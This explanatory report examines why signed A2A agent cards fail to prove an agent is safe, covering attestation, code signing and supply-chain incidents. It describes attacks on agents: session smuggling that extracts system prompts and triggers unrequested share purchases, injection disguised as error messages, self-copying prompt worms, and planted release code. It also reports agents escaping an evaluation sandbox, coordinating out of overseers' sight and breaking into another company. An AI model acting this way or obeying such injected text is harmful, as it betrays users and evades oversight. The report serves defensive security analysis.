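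Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the supplier may not know about the theft until a false card turns up. Website owners face a similar problem, but they can spot TLS certificates they never requested in the public logs where certificate authorities record the ones they issue. The A2A signing rules provide no such log for cards.

### Agents that misbehave and providers that deceive

An agent can also do harm without any attacker. The invoice agent might misread an amount, or a new version of its model might accept account numbers that only partly match. *AI Identity* lists invented tool calls and changes in behavior between model versions, alongside prompt injection, as ways a correctly authenticated agent can exceed its mandate. The manufacturer loses the same money as it would in an attack, but the supplier has no intruder to remove and has to repair or retrain the agent.

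Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish an attacker who registers a domain to publish a malicious card from one who takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card. They consider the takeover more serious because clients may already have vetted the provider or put it on a list of approved partners. A careful review can keep out a provider that was dishonest from the start, but it gives clients little information about whether a provider has been compromised since.

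In their takeover scenario the card changes, so a client with a pinned key could still reject it. If an intruder alters only the agent, the card stays the same, and checking it against the pinned key won't reveal the compromise.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The signature check uses only the card, the signature and the public key.
2. The agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and the text it receives.
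3. Many compromises change something in the second list and nothing in the first.

If an attack leaves the agent's card, signature and public key unchanged, the signature check gives the same result before and after the attack because its inputs are the same. Using a stronger signature algorithm or checking the card before every task would not change this.

The first premise follows from the verification steps in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which never involve the running agent. A client may also check that the key is still valid, but a break-in at the agent does not revoke the key. The second premise describes how these programs work. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and how far better cards or keys could reduce the range of compromises it covers.

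*AI Identity* reaches a similar conclusion about agent authentication in general. It compares tokens, certificates and signed cards to containers. Current methods authenticate the container but do not check the model's weights, its instructions or the purpose of its next action.

### The same argument in numbers

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a client contacts 100,000 agents, of which 5% are impostors. Impostors pass the signature check 0.1% of the time, perhaps with a stolen key. Genuine agents pass 99% of the time and otherwise fail because of software faults. 2% of the genuine agents are compromised in a way that leaves the card untouched.

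| Kind of agent | Before the check | Pass the check | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | 5,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
| Genuine but compromised | 1,900 | 1,881 | 2.0% |
| Genuine and uncompromised | 93,100 | 92,169 | 98.0% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the same results:

```
Chance of an impostor, given a valid signature:
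(0.05 × 0.001) / (0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00005 = 0.005%

Chance that a genuine agent is compromised, given a valid signature:
(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.02 = 2%
```

In the second calculation, the 0.99 appears in every term and cancels out. Evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. A genuine agent is about 990 times as likely as an impostor to present a valid signature, but a compromised agent is just as likely to present one as an uncompromised agent.

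The check is still well worth having in this example because it cuts the total share of dangerous agents from 6.9% to 2.0%. But the benefit comes entirely from removing impostors. If other protections had already limited impostors to 0.1% of the client's contacts, the check would reduce the total only from about 2.1% to 2.0%.

### A fingerprint of the software in the card

One objection is that the publisher could add a hash of the agent's model and instructions to the card. If either changed, the hash would no longer match.

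Several proposals tie an agent's identity to its model, code or other components. *AI Identity* describes a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's DID document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. *InterSAGE* derives an agent's identifier from its developer, its code package and the setting it runs in. *VET Your Agent* (2025) extends the agent card into an "Agent Identity Document", which lists the agent's components and the data needed to check their outputs. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document.

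A hash in a signed card is only the publisher's statement about its software. The manufacturer can't compute the hash because it has no access to the supplier's server. If an intruder edits the instructions there, the card keeps the old hash and signature. To detect the change, the client needs attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running.

A hash also suits some parts of an agent better than others. Model weights and basic instructions stay the same for long periods, but memory may change with every task. If the hash covers memory, the supplier has to sign a new card whenever the memory changes. If it doesn't, an attacker can plant a false note there without affecting the hash. A supplier that rents its model from another company can't hash the weights. *VET Your Agent* allows for this by recording the address of the model service together with, for example,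 the public key of a notary that vouches for the service's replies.

A hash combined with attestation can reveal a replaced model or rewritten instructions, which narrows the third premise. It does not help with an attack that consists only of text, because a genuine model with its approved instructions can still obey a line of text in a forged invoice.

### Keys that expire quickly

The supplier can limit the damage from a copied key by changing its keys often. If a thief copies a key at a random moment, half of its lifetime remains on average, which is six months for a key that lasts a year and 30 minutes for one that lasts an hour.

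Short-lived keys work less well against an intruder who stays on the agent's server, because the server receives each new key too. SPIRE, the identity software that Kagenti uses, can check a program's service account and the digest of its software package before it issues a certificate, but an intruder who manipulates the agent from inside the approved program inherits its identity. The key's lifetime is irrelevant against an attacker who only plants text for the agent to read, because that attacker never uses a key.

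Short-lived keys could also help with altered builds. Red Hat is exploring build-time signatures that would use Sigstore, a system for signing software, and short-lived certificates that name the pipeline. A client could then reject a card that someone altered after the build. Red Hat expects that an attacker would have to compromise both the pipeline and the identity of the running program. But an intruder who fully controls the pipeline might not need to compromise the program's identity, since the pipeline would sign the altered card and deliver it to the genuine program.

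### Attackers who alter the card

An attacker who hijacks an agent might also rewrite its card, as in the attack LevelBlue demonstrated. The signature check can catch this change if the supplier keeps its signing key on another system.

Suppose one in five attackers makes this mistake. A compromised agent then passes the check 79.2% of the time instead of 99%, and the chance that a genuine agent with a valid signature is compromised falls from 2% to 1.6%. The check then provides only a little evidence, and attackers can learn not to change the card. The thief in the running example has no need to change it, because the thief wants to falsify answers about invoices and the invoice agent already receives those questions.

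A failed check is also weak evidence of an attack, because faulty software can cause failures too. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, AISIX 0.10.0, a program that forwards traffic between agents, changes the addresses in a card but keeps the old signatures, so every signed card that passes through it fails verification. Staff who have seen many such failures may not suspect an attack when one occurs.

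### Someone to hold responsible

A signature can help the client after something goes wrong, even if it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The signed card is evidence that Example Supplies offered an agent at a certain address to confirm invoices. The manufacturer knows whom to call, and the supplier can't easily deny its connection to the agent. A supplier that expects to answer for its agent also has a reason to protect it, which may reduce the number of compromises.

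The signature covers the card but not the agent's answers, so it can't prove that the supplier's agent confirmed a particular invoice. The manufacturer has its own records of the exchange, but the supplier could dispute them. TLS doesn't settle such a dispute, because both sides hold the keys that protect the messages during a connection, and either could have fabricated a record afterward. The supplier would have to sign each confirmation separately to give the manufacturer proof that a third party could check.

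If a supplier's key is stolen, the supplier can also argue that the thief signed the card. A2A signatures carry no date, so nobody can tell from the card whether it was signed before or after the theft. The companies can deal with this in their contract, for example by making the supplier responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the theft.

It may also be unclear who is at fault. *A2A and MCP Agent Security*, a guide for software developers, raises the question of who is accountable when an agent exceeds the authority another agent gave it. This could include both agents' operators, the people who set the rules on a gateway between them, and a person who approved an unclear request. If the purchasing agent forwarded the forged invoice that misled the invoice agent, both companies contributed to the loss.

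Accountability does little to deter the attacker, since the signature identifies the company whose agent the attacker hijacked. It deters a dishonest provider more, but only if that provider has a real legal identity and something to lose.

### The precedent of code signing

Software companies have signed their programs for decades. Before a computer installs an update, it can check that the update came from a known company and that nobody has altered it since the company signed it. The check has the same limitation as a signed card, because it can't show whether someone altered the program before the company signed it.

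Attackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a US company, used to build Orion, its software for monitoring corporate networks. They installed a program that waited for each build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds' normal process then signed the result with the company's genuine key, so the attackers did not need to steal it.

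SolarWinds distributed the altered updates from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The signature check worked correctly on every copy. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Software signing remained standard practice afterward because without it, anyone who could intercept an update could alter it. But the case shows that malicious software can carry a valid signature from an honest company for months.

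An agent card's signature covers less than the signature on an Orion update did. The Orion signature covered the code that customers ran, so an investigator could take the signed file apart and find the back door in it. The card's signature covers only a description of the agent, so the manufacturer has no signed code to examine.

### When clients relax their checks

A SolarWinds support page advised customers to exclude Orion's folders from antivirus scans, so some of them checked the software less closely because it came from a known supplier. Companies could make the same mistake with agents whose identity has been verified.

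The earlier illustrative figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the manufacturer's staff used to check every confirmation by hand and caught 90% of the false ones, and that every impostor or compromised agent sends a false confirmation.

| Protection | Dangerous agents | False confirmations that staff miss | Confirmations that are false and go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check only | 6.9% | 10% | 0.69% |
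| Signature check and manual check | 2.0% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Signature check only | 2.0% | 100% | 2.0% |

If the manufacturer replaces its manual check with the signature check, its losses almost triple, even though the signature check works as intended. With these figures, the switch would reduce losses only if staff had been catching fewer than about 71% of false confirmations.

A trusted identity can sway language models too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators, agents that divide a job among several subordinate agents. In each task, the orchestrator had four subordinates, one with a risky goal. The researchers could change a subordinate's displayed identity without changing the model behind it.

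In one run, a user wanted to free disk space, and the available cleaning program would delete every cache directory. The researchers had swapped the labels identifying which subordinates belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator let an outside model labeled as family run the program, while the model that was actually from its family only inspected the program. Another subordinate checked the work after the files were gone.

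Across 27,826 valid runs, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When another subordinate contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72% of cases on average across 16 systems, with averages for individual systems ranging from 48% to 100%. When the orchestrator had consulted all four subordinates, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

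These experiments used displayed labels, not signed cards, and the 72% does not measure the effect of identity alone, because an orchestrator can ignore a warning for other reasons. A signature could prevent someone from swapping the labels, but it would not stop an orchestrator from giving too much weight to a correct label. If the agent with the trusted name is compromised, that extra trust helps the attacker.

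Hiding the identity labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently of the three defenses that Mao and colleagues tried. A client could do something similar with signed cards. It would use ordinary code to verify the signature and reject impostors, then leave the partner's name and verified status out of the prompt its model uses to judge the answer.

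## Attacks carried out through trusted agents

After the purchasing agent verifies the supplier's card, it exchanges messages with the invoice agent, but the card's signature does not cover them. An attacker who controls the invoice agent, or only some of the text it reads, can try to use these messages to extract confidential data, trigger an unrequested action or pass instructions to other agents. Researchers have done all three in test systems. The two best-documented incidents of 2025 began more conventionally, one with a tampered software release and the other with stolen access tokens.

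### A remote agent that questions its client

At the end of October 2025, Unit 42 published two demonstrations of an attack on A2A that it calls agent session smuggling. In both, the client agent was a financial assistant that could look up a user's investments and buy shares, and the remote agent was a research assistant that supplied market news. The researchers played the attacker and controlled only the research assistant, so they could influence the financial assistant only by sending it messages.

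In the first demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which asked several harmless-looking clarification questions before answering. In replying to them, the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools and the user's entire earlier conversation. Its activity log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final result. The user received a news briefing as usual.

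In the second demonstration, the research assistant again delivered the news, but first it sent the financial assistant additional "requirements" for processing the request. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares without asking the user. Unit 42 saw this because it used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat application would probably have shown only the final answer.

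Unit 42 reported no success rate and had not seen anyone use the attack outside its tests. The attack can work under any protocol in which agents remember a conversation and trust their partners, and it doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, but A2A exists largely to connect agents that belong to different organizations.

A signed card would have helped if the attacker had set up a false research assistant, because a client with a suitable trust anchor would have rejected its card. But if the attacker had taken over a research assistant that the client already trusted, the card would have passed. Unit 42 recommends signed cards and acknowledges this limit. It also says they provide a tamper-evident record of all interactions. That claim is too strong, because an A2A card's signature doesn't cover the conversation.

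### Why several turns give an attacker more room

Remote agents often have good reasons to ask the client questions, for example when an order number is missing. A client that never answered would fail at many ordinary tasks, so a compromised agent can mix malicious questions with legitimate ones.

A thief who controls the invoice agent but can send only one reply has to write it without knowing which tools the purchasing agent has, what its instructions forbid or how it reacts to unusual requests. In a longer conversation, the thief can find out. The invoice agent might ask which department ordered the goods, then whether other invoices are open, and later who approves large payments. Each question sounds normal in an accounts department, but the thief can combine the answers to work out which false request is most likely to succeed. Similarly, Unit 42's second demonstration assumes that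 the attacker knows the financial assistant's tools, and its first shows one way to learn about them.

The attacker can also try more than once. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64 = 64%
```

Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused one request may also refuse similar ones, which lowers the figure. But an attacker can use a language model to read each refusal and adapt the next message, which raises the figure.

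Filters that inspect messages one at a time may find nothing wrong, because the messages are harmful only in combination. The client's model works from the whole exchange, including its own earlier answers, so once it has revealed half of its instructions, a request for the other half can look like a normal continuation.

Unit 42 cites earlier research in which attacks over several turns were significantly harder to defend against than single messages. It didn't test single-reply versions of its own demonstrations, so they don't show how much the extra turns contributed.

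The paper describes tools connected through MCP as less suitable for this kind of attack. An MCP server usually handles each call separately and runs fixed code rather than a model. Such a tool can return harmful text, but it can't easily adjust the text to the client's last answer.

### Honest agents that run harmful code

One message can sometimes be enough for an attack, even if it comes from an agent that no attacker controls. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks in which several agents work for one user. In most of the setups, an orchestrator chose each step and assigned it to an agent that could read files, browse the web or run code. All the agents were honest, and the attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the system to open.

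Agents in such a system pass each other both content, such as the text of a web page, and status reports, such as error messages. The orchestrator relies on the status reports to decide what to do next, so the researchers disguised their malicious text as an error message. The agent that opened the page or file passed the message on as if it were a report about its own work, and in response the orchestrator had another agent run the attacker's code.

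Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone else's purpose without detecting that it is doing so. The orchestrator might have rejected a stranger's request to run a program, but the attacker's request reaches it through an agent it trusts.

A malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, every attempt succeeded. Older prompt injections, which try to redirect a single agent, almost never got the same systems to run harmful code. A company that tests its agents one by one could therefore conclude they are safe and still have a vulnerable system.

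Refusals by individual agents didn't always help either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote it, with a comment warning not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator recognized that running the file might be dangerous and decided to read it safely instead. It created and read a harmless dummy file, noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, and then ran the original file.

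Signed cards for all these agents would not have prevented the attacks, because every agent was what it claimed to be and the web page had no card to check. The experiments ran within one user's system, but the same weakness could affect agents from different companies. If the invoice agent passes on a false error message from a forged invoice, the purchasing agent receives it from a verified partner. The study dates from March 2025, so newer models may handle these particular messages better.

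### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can also plant text that tells an agent to repeat it in whatever the agent writes next. Any agent that reads that output may repeat the text too, so the attack can spread like a computer worm, and the attacker has to reach only the first agent.

An early study, Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, tried this with email assistants. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes it, the researchers used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The assistants stored incoming emails and looked them up when writing new ones. An email containing malicious instructions could get an assistant to copy them into its next email and add confidential details from its user's mail. In one configuration, about one in five generated emails compromised another assistant. The confidential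 details went to the emails' recipients, who did not necessarily include the attacker.

An infection that spreads between agents grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If one in five assistants that receive an infected message is compromised, each compromised assistant would have to write to more than five clean ones for the infection to grow. The same rate could therefore be harmless in a small office and serious in a company where everyone writes dozens of emails a day.

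A later study, *Prompt Infection*, showed that instructions can also spread through direct messages between agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that both studies used handwritten attacks and tested them only in specific applications.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent that can use its owner's files, programs and chat accounts. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers ran unmodified copies on an isolated network and gave the attacker only abilities that any stranger has, such as posting in a shared chat channel or publishing a web page or an add-on.

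A successful attack had three stages. The victim agent wrote the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, which it reads whenever it starts. It then carried out a harmful task at each start, such as collecting information about the computer. Finally, it passed the instructions to other agents in its chat channels. In one variant, the infected agent sent persuasive follow-up messages if its target didn't comply at first, so this attack also used a longer conversation.

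The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five language models, and 63% succeeded. Attacks through add-ons succeeded 82% of the time and worked against every model. In separate tests, the instructions traveled over up to five hops, where a hop is one transfer from an agent to the next. If each transfer had an independent 63% chance, a chain of five would be fairly rare:

```
0.63^5 ≈ 0.10 = 10%
```

But this is the chance for a single chain. If every infected agent met two clean ones, it would infect 1.26 of them on average, so the infection as a whole could still grow.

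The chains usually broke because models paraphrase, and an agent that puts the instructions in its own words may leave out the part about passing them on. The variants with web pages and add-ons partly avoided this problem, since each new victim fetched the original text.

A check on the sender's identity might have stopped the stranger's first message. It would have done little after that, because every later message came from a genuine agent that the recipient might already trust. A2A's signed cards wouldn't provide this check, because they don't identify the sender of a request.

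### Assistants that only exchange documents

*AgentWorm* required agents to share chat channels. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), the agents had no contact with each other. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and only the people exchanged files. If Alice's assistant read a poisoned report, it could store the instructions in its memory. When Alice later asked for a handover note on something else, the assistant could put the instructions into the note, where Bob's assistant would read them.

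At the start, the attacker controlled a single document. In the main version of the attack, the attacker also ran an outside web service. Infected assistants sent their drafts to this service, which returned them with a fresh copy of the instructions. Less of the instructions was lost through paraphrasing, because an assistant no longer had to retain the full text.

The researchers created 36 simulated settings, including customer support, healthcare administration and home life, each with 3 to 12 assistants. For each model they attacked, they used another AI agent, under human supervision, to improve the attack's wording in 12 of the settings. They then tested the final wording, without further changes, in new settings and with new malicious goals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack's instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants in the larger simulations, over up to eight hops.

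The result depends on the attacker's web service. If a company blocks its assistants from contacting unknown servers, the instructions degrade from one document to the next. *Share-Borne AI Virus* summarizes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, which tried to spread instructions through social media posts and never achieved a second hop. The paper shows that a determined attacker can do much better, at least in a simulation where nobody reads the documents closely.

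Signatures would not have stopped this chain, because Bob's assistant received a real note from Alice and a signature would have correctly identified her as the sender.

AI companies have begun to look for this problem themselves. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal system GPT-Red had found self-copying instructions in simulated environments, where agents copied them into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such instructions. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies how ideas and harmful instructions spread within teams of coding agents.

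All these experiments used email, chat channels, files or direct messages within a team, so the rate of spread between companies over A2A is unknown. An agent like the supplier's could spread an infection widely because it answers all of the supplier's customers. If it stored a poisoned note and repeated it in its answers, each customer's agent would get the note from a verified partner. But an invoice confirmation is a short data record, with less room for hidden instructions than an email or a report.

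### What the percentages count

The measured rates in these studies look similar but describe different things, so they can't be ranked.

| Study | Result | What the percentage counts | What favored the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | 45–64% | Attempts in which a web page led to harmful code being run | Frameworks close to their default settings |
| Morris II | About 20% | Generated emails that compromised another assistant | Assistants that stored incoming mail automatically |
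| Zhang and colleagues | 63% | Successful trials across five models | Default settings, without a sandbox |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 60–80% | Assistants reached in a simulation | Wording tuned to each model, plus an outside service |

The last figure counts assistants after many document exchanges, while the others count single attempts or messages. Even a weak attack can eventually reach most assistants in a group if they exchange enough documents.

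None of these percentages estimates how often companies will suffer such attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, stopped their attack completely. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had the decisive controls switched on. Their 63% figure therefore applies to unprotected installations, which seem to be the most common kind.

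### A planted prompt in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can install as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS then distributed as an official release.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to an access token for GitHub, where AWS keeps the extension's source code. The token was part of the system that builds the extension and had more permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add code to the source, and the build system automatically included that code in the next release.

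The attacker designed the code to call the command-line version of Amazon Q, according to the vulnerability notice in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. The genuine extension would therefore have passed the attacker's instructions to a second genuine agent on the programmer's computer. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the instructions were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

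The planted code contained a syntax error, so the call to the second agent failed. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. It replaced the token, withdrew the release, published version 1.85.0 and told customers to remove every copy of the old version.

The extension runs on the user's own computer and is not a remote agent in A2A, so no agent card was involved. A signed card would not have helped against a similar attack on the supplier's invoice agent, because the attacker would not have needed to change the card. Checking the software file against the official release would not have helped either, because the file that customers should remove, version 1.84.0, was the official release. AWS published its hash so that customers could identify it.

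AWS's account is first-hand evidence that an attacker can plant instructions for an agent through its provider's own release process. It is not evidence of how much damage Amazon Q would have done, since the agent might have refused some of the instructions or asked the user first.

### Stolen access tokens from Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent for companies' websites. Customers can connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do so, they grant Drift an OAuth token, which lets a program use an account without the password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many connected accounts.

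Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March through June. The Hacker News (2025), citing Salesloft's statement, reported that they later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens customers had granted.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and access keys that could open other systems. On August 9 they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known use. On August 28, Google advised Drift's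 customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. Neither figure is a count of actual victims, because the first includes organizations that may have lost nothing and the second leaves out any affected companies that hadn't confirmed it.

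The attackers didn't need prompt injection because they could use the chat agent's permissions directly, and Google's account doesn't describe any manipulation of the agent's model. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The requests came with tokens that Salesforce's customers had granted to Drift, and Salesforce had no reason to doubt the tokens until someone noticed the theft.

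A signed card would have made no difference, because it identifies the agent being called and the attackers were the callers. In A2A, a thief who stole the purchasing agent's token for the invoice agent could likewise send requests in the manufacturer's name. The supplier's server would check the token and accept it.

### Agents that misbehave together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents coordinated through an unapproved message board and sometimes adopted goals from one another. Signed cards would not have stopped them, because their identity was not in question.

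### No reported case with a signed A2A card

AWS, Google and OpenAI do not mention signed A2A cards in their accounts of these incidents. The dates alone make a connection to signed cards unlikely for the two 2025 incidents. AWS withdrew the tampered extension shortly before A2A added a signature field. The attackers began using Drift's tokens about a week after A2A added the field and seven months before the text of the signing procedure was final.

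There is too little evidence to conclude that agents with signed cards are safer in practice. The signing procedure is new, and nobody knows how many companies use it. An attack through a signed agent could also go undetected for a long time, and a company that discovered one might settle it privately with its partner.

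## Checking the running software as well as the card

Besides the agent card, a supplier can sign the output of its build pipeline, the instruction files its agent uses and each answer the agent gives. A processor can also sign a record of the software it has loaded. Checking each of these signatures reveals some compromises that checking the card's signature does not.

### Signing the card in the build pipeline

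Kagenti's check still passes if someone alters a card before the program that serves it starts. Red Hat planned to close this gap with a second signature, made during the build. Its example of a compromised pipeline was hypothetical.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a working version from August, in a tool called Rossoctl. It uses Sigstore and signs a card as follows:

1. The build pipeline runs on GitHub and gets an identity token that names the code repository and the workflow, the script GitHub is running.
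2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate for a new key. The certificate is valid for minutes.
3. The pipeline signs the card and adds a record of the repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The pipeline discards the private key.

This leaves no long-lived key to steal. Rossoctl later verifies the signature, compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects, and confirms that the signing appears in the log. It can therefore detect a card that someone altered in storage after the build, but if an attacker altered the card earlier, the pipeline signs the altered version.

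The check is also vulnerable to a downgrade attack. Even in its strict setting, Rossoctl accepts cards without a Sigstore signature so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An intruder who can replace a stored card can remove this signature along with the correct address.

### What a public log adds

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Such logs usually hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on, forming a tree with a single hash at the top that represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion entries. If the operator changed an old entry, the top hash would no longer match the one outsiders had saved.

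The log provides a date for agent cards, which A2A signatures lack. If someone steals the supplier's signing credentials, both companies can see which cards the pipeline signed before the theft. The supplier can also watch the log for signatures it didn't request. The log doesn't block a false card, though, and it helps only if somebody reads it.

An attacker who gets into a company's pipeline can sign cards in the company's name. Sigstore's *getting started*, a guide to its tool for agent cards, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that a signer cannot deny having signed a card.

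### Malicious packages with valid signatures

This happened on May 11, 2026, to TanStack, a project that publishes JavaScript libraries. Attackers released 84 malicious package files in its name, all with valid Sigstore signatures. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build pipelines, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
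2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of components that the release workflow later reused.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code copied the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The signed records named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a comparison like Rossoctl's would have passed them. The records were also accurate, since that pipeline really had run. The failure was in the separation between builds. SLSA's Level 3 requires a pipeline to stop builds from tampering with each other's caches and from reaching signing secrets. Those protections would have blocked this attack, but TanStack's packages had only Level 2 protection.

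Two other checks could have exposed the attack. Both workflow runs published packages but ended in failure, and an alert on that combination could have shortened the exposure by hours. An independent party could also have built the libraries from the same source on its own machines, which would not have had the poisoned cache. If the build normally gives identical results, the mismatch between that party's files and the published ones would have revealed the tampering.

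Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42 reports that these packages also had valid build records. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the packages belonged to the web interface of its cloud console, and the company published no release of the console during the compromise. Rebuilding from source would not have exposed this attack, because the attackers bypassed review and put their code into the source. A client would have needed signed evidence that a second person had approved the change.

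Neither attack involved agent cards, but an attacker with the same access could have altered a card and obtained a valid build signature for it.

### Signed skills

An agent's instructions often include skill files that its developer downloaded from someone else. NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes, which it describes as a public experiment. The signature covers every file in a skill's folder, and a developer can check it against NVIDIA's root certificate after downloading the skill. Before publication, NVIDIA scans each skill for risks such as hidden instructions, dangerous code and requests for more access than the skill needs.

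The check fails if someone alters a signed file on the way to the supplier. But NVIDIA's sample command includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which, as the name suggests, lets a folder pass even if it contains extra files that the signature doesn't cover. An agent might then read a file that NVIDIA never saw.

The signature also can't reveal a harmful skill that the scan missed. It protects the supplier more than the manufacturer, because the manufacturer can't see which skills the invoice agent has loaded or whether anyone changed them after installation.

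### How remote attestation works

With remote attestation, the manufacturer can check what the supplier's machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The procedure below follows *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), adapted to the invoice agent:

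1. The supplier starts the agent in a TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, called the measurement.
2. The purchasing agent sends a nonce, a fresh random value.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. Its signing key has a certificate chain that leads back to the chipmaker.
4. The purchasing agent's software checks the chain and the nonce, then compares the measurement with an approved value.

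An agent has several components, and the platform can combine them into one measurement by updating it each time it loads something:

```
new measurement = hash(old measurement + hash(next component))
```

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. A malicious component that loads late cannot hide the fact that it loaded, because it would have to find an input that returns the hash to the approved value.

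The nonce prevents an intruder from reusing a report made before the break-in, but only if the verifying software handles it properly. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, a 2026 paper, reports a weakness in how some of this software handles the nonce.

The report must also be tied to the connection. Otherwise an intruder could run a modified agent, forward the nonce to an unmodified machine and return that machine's report. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform for attested agents that prevents this by including a hash of its public key in the report. The client then uses that key to set up encryption, so only the attested platform can read the client's requests.

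### A changed prompt and a poisoned invoice

The intruder from the earlier example adds a line to the invoice agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) telling it to confirm a thief's bank account. If the platform includes the prompt in the measurement, the measurement no longer matches the expected value, and the purchasing agent stops before it sends an invoice. If the platform measures only the program, and the program reads its prompt from an ordinary file, the measurement stays the same and the attack succeeds.

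A thief could instead leave the prompt untouched and hide the same instruction in a forged invoice. The program, model and prompt would still match their approved values. The invoice arrives after the measurement, and nobody could have approved its hash in advance because every invoice is new. The hardware would sign a correct report even though the agent may obey the thief.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested both kinds of attack in a simulation where agents handled student records. Their system compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions before the model runs. They tried each attack with five wordings on five models, three times each.

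| Attack | Stopped without the comparison | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides an instruction in the data | 52% | 52% |

The 100% figures are expected, since comparing hashes always catches a changed prompt. The 27% figure is more informative because it shows how rarely the models refused the tampered instructions on their own. The 52% figure is an average of widely varying results. Two models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five models were small or older, so current ones may do better.

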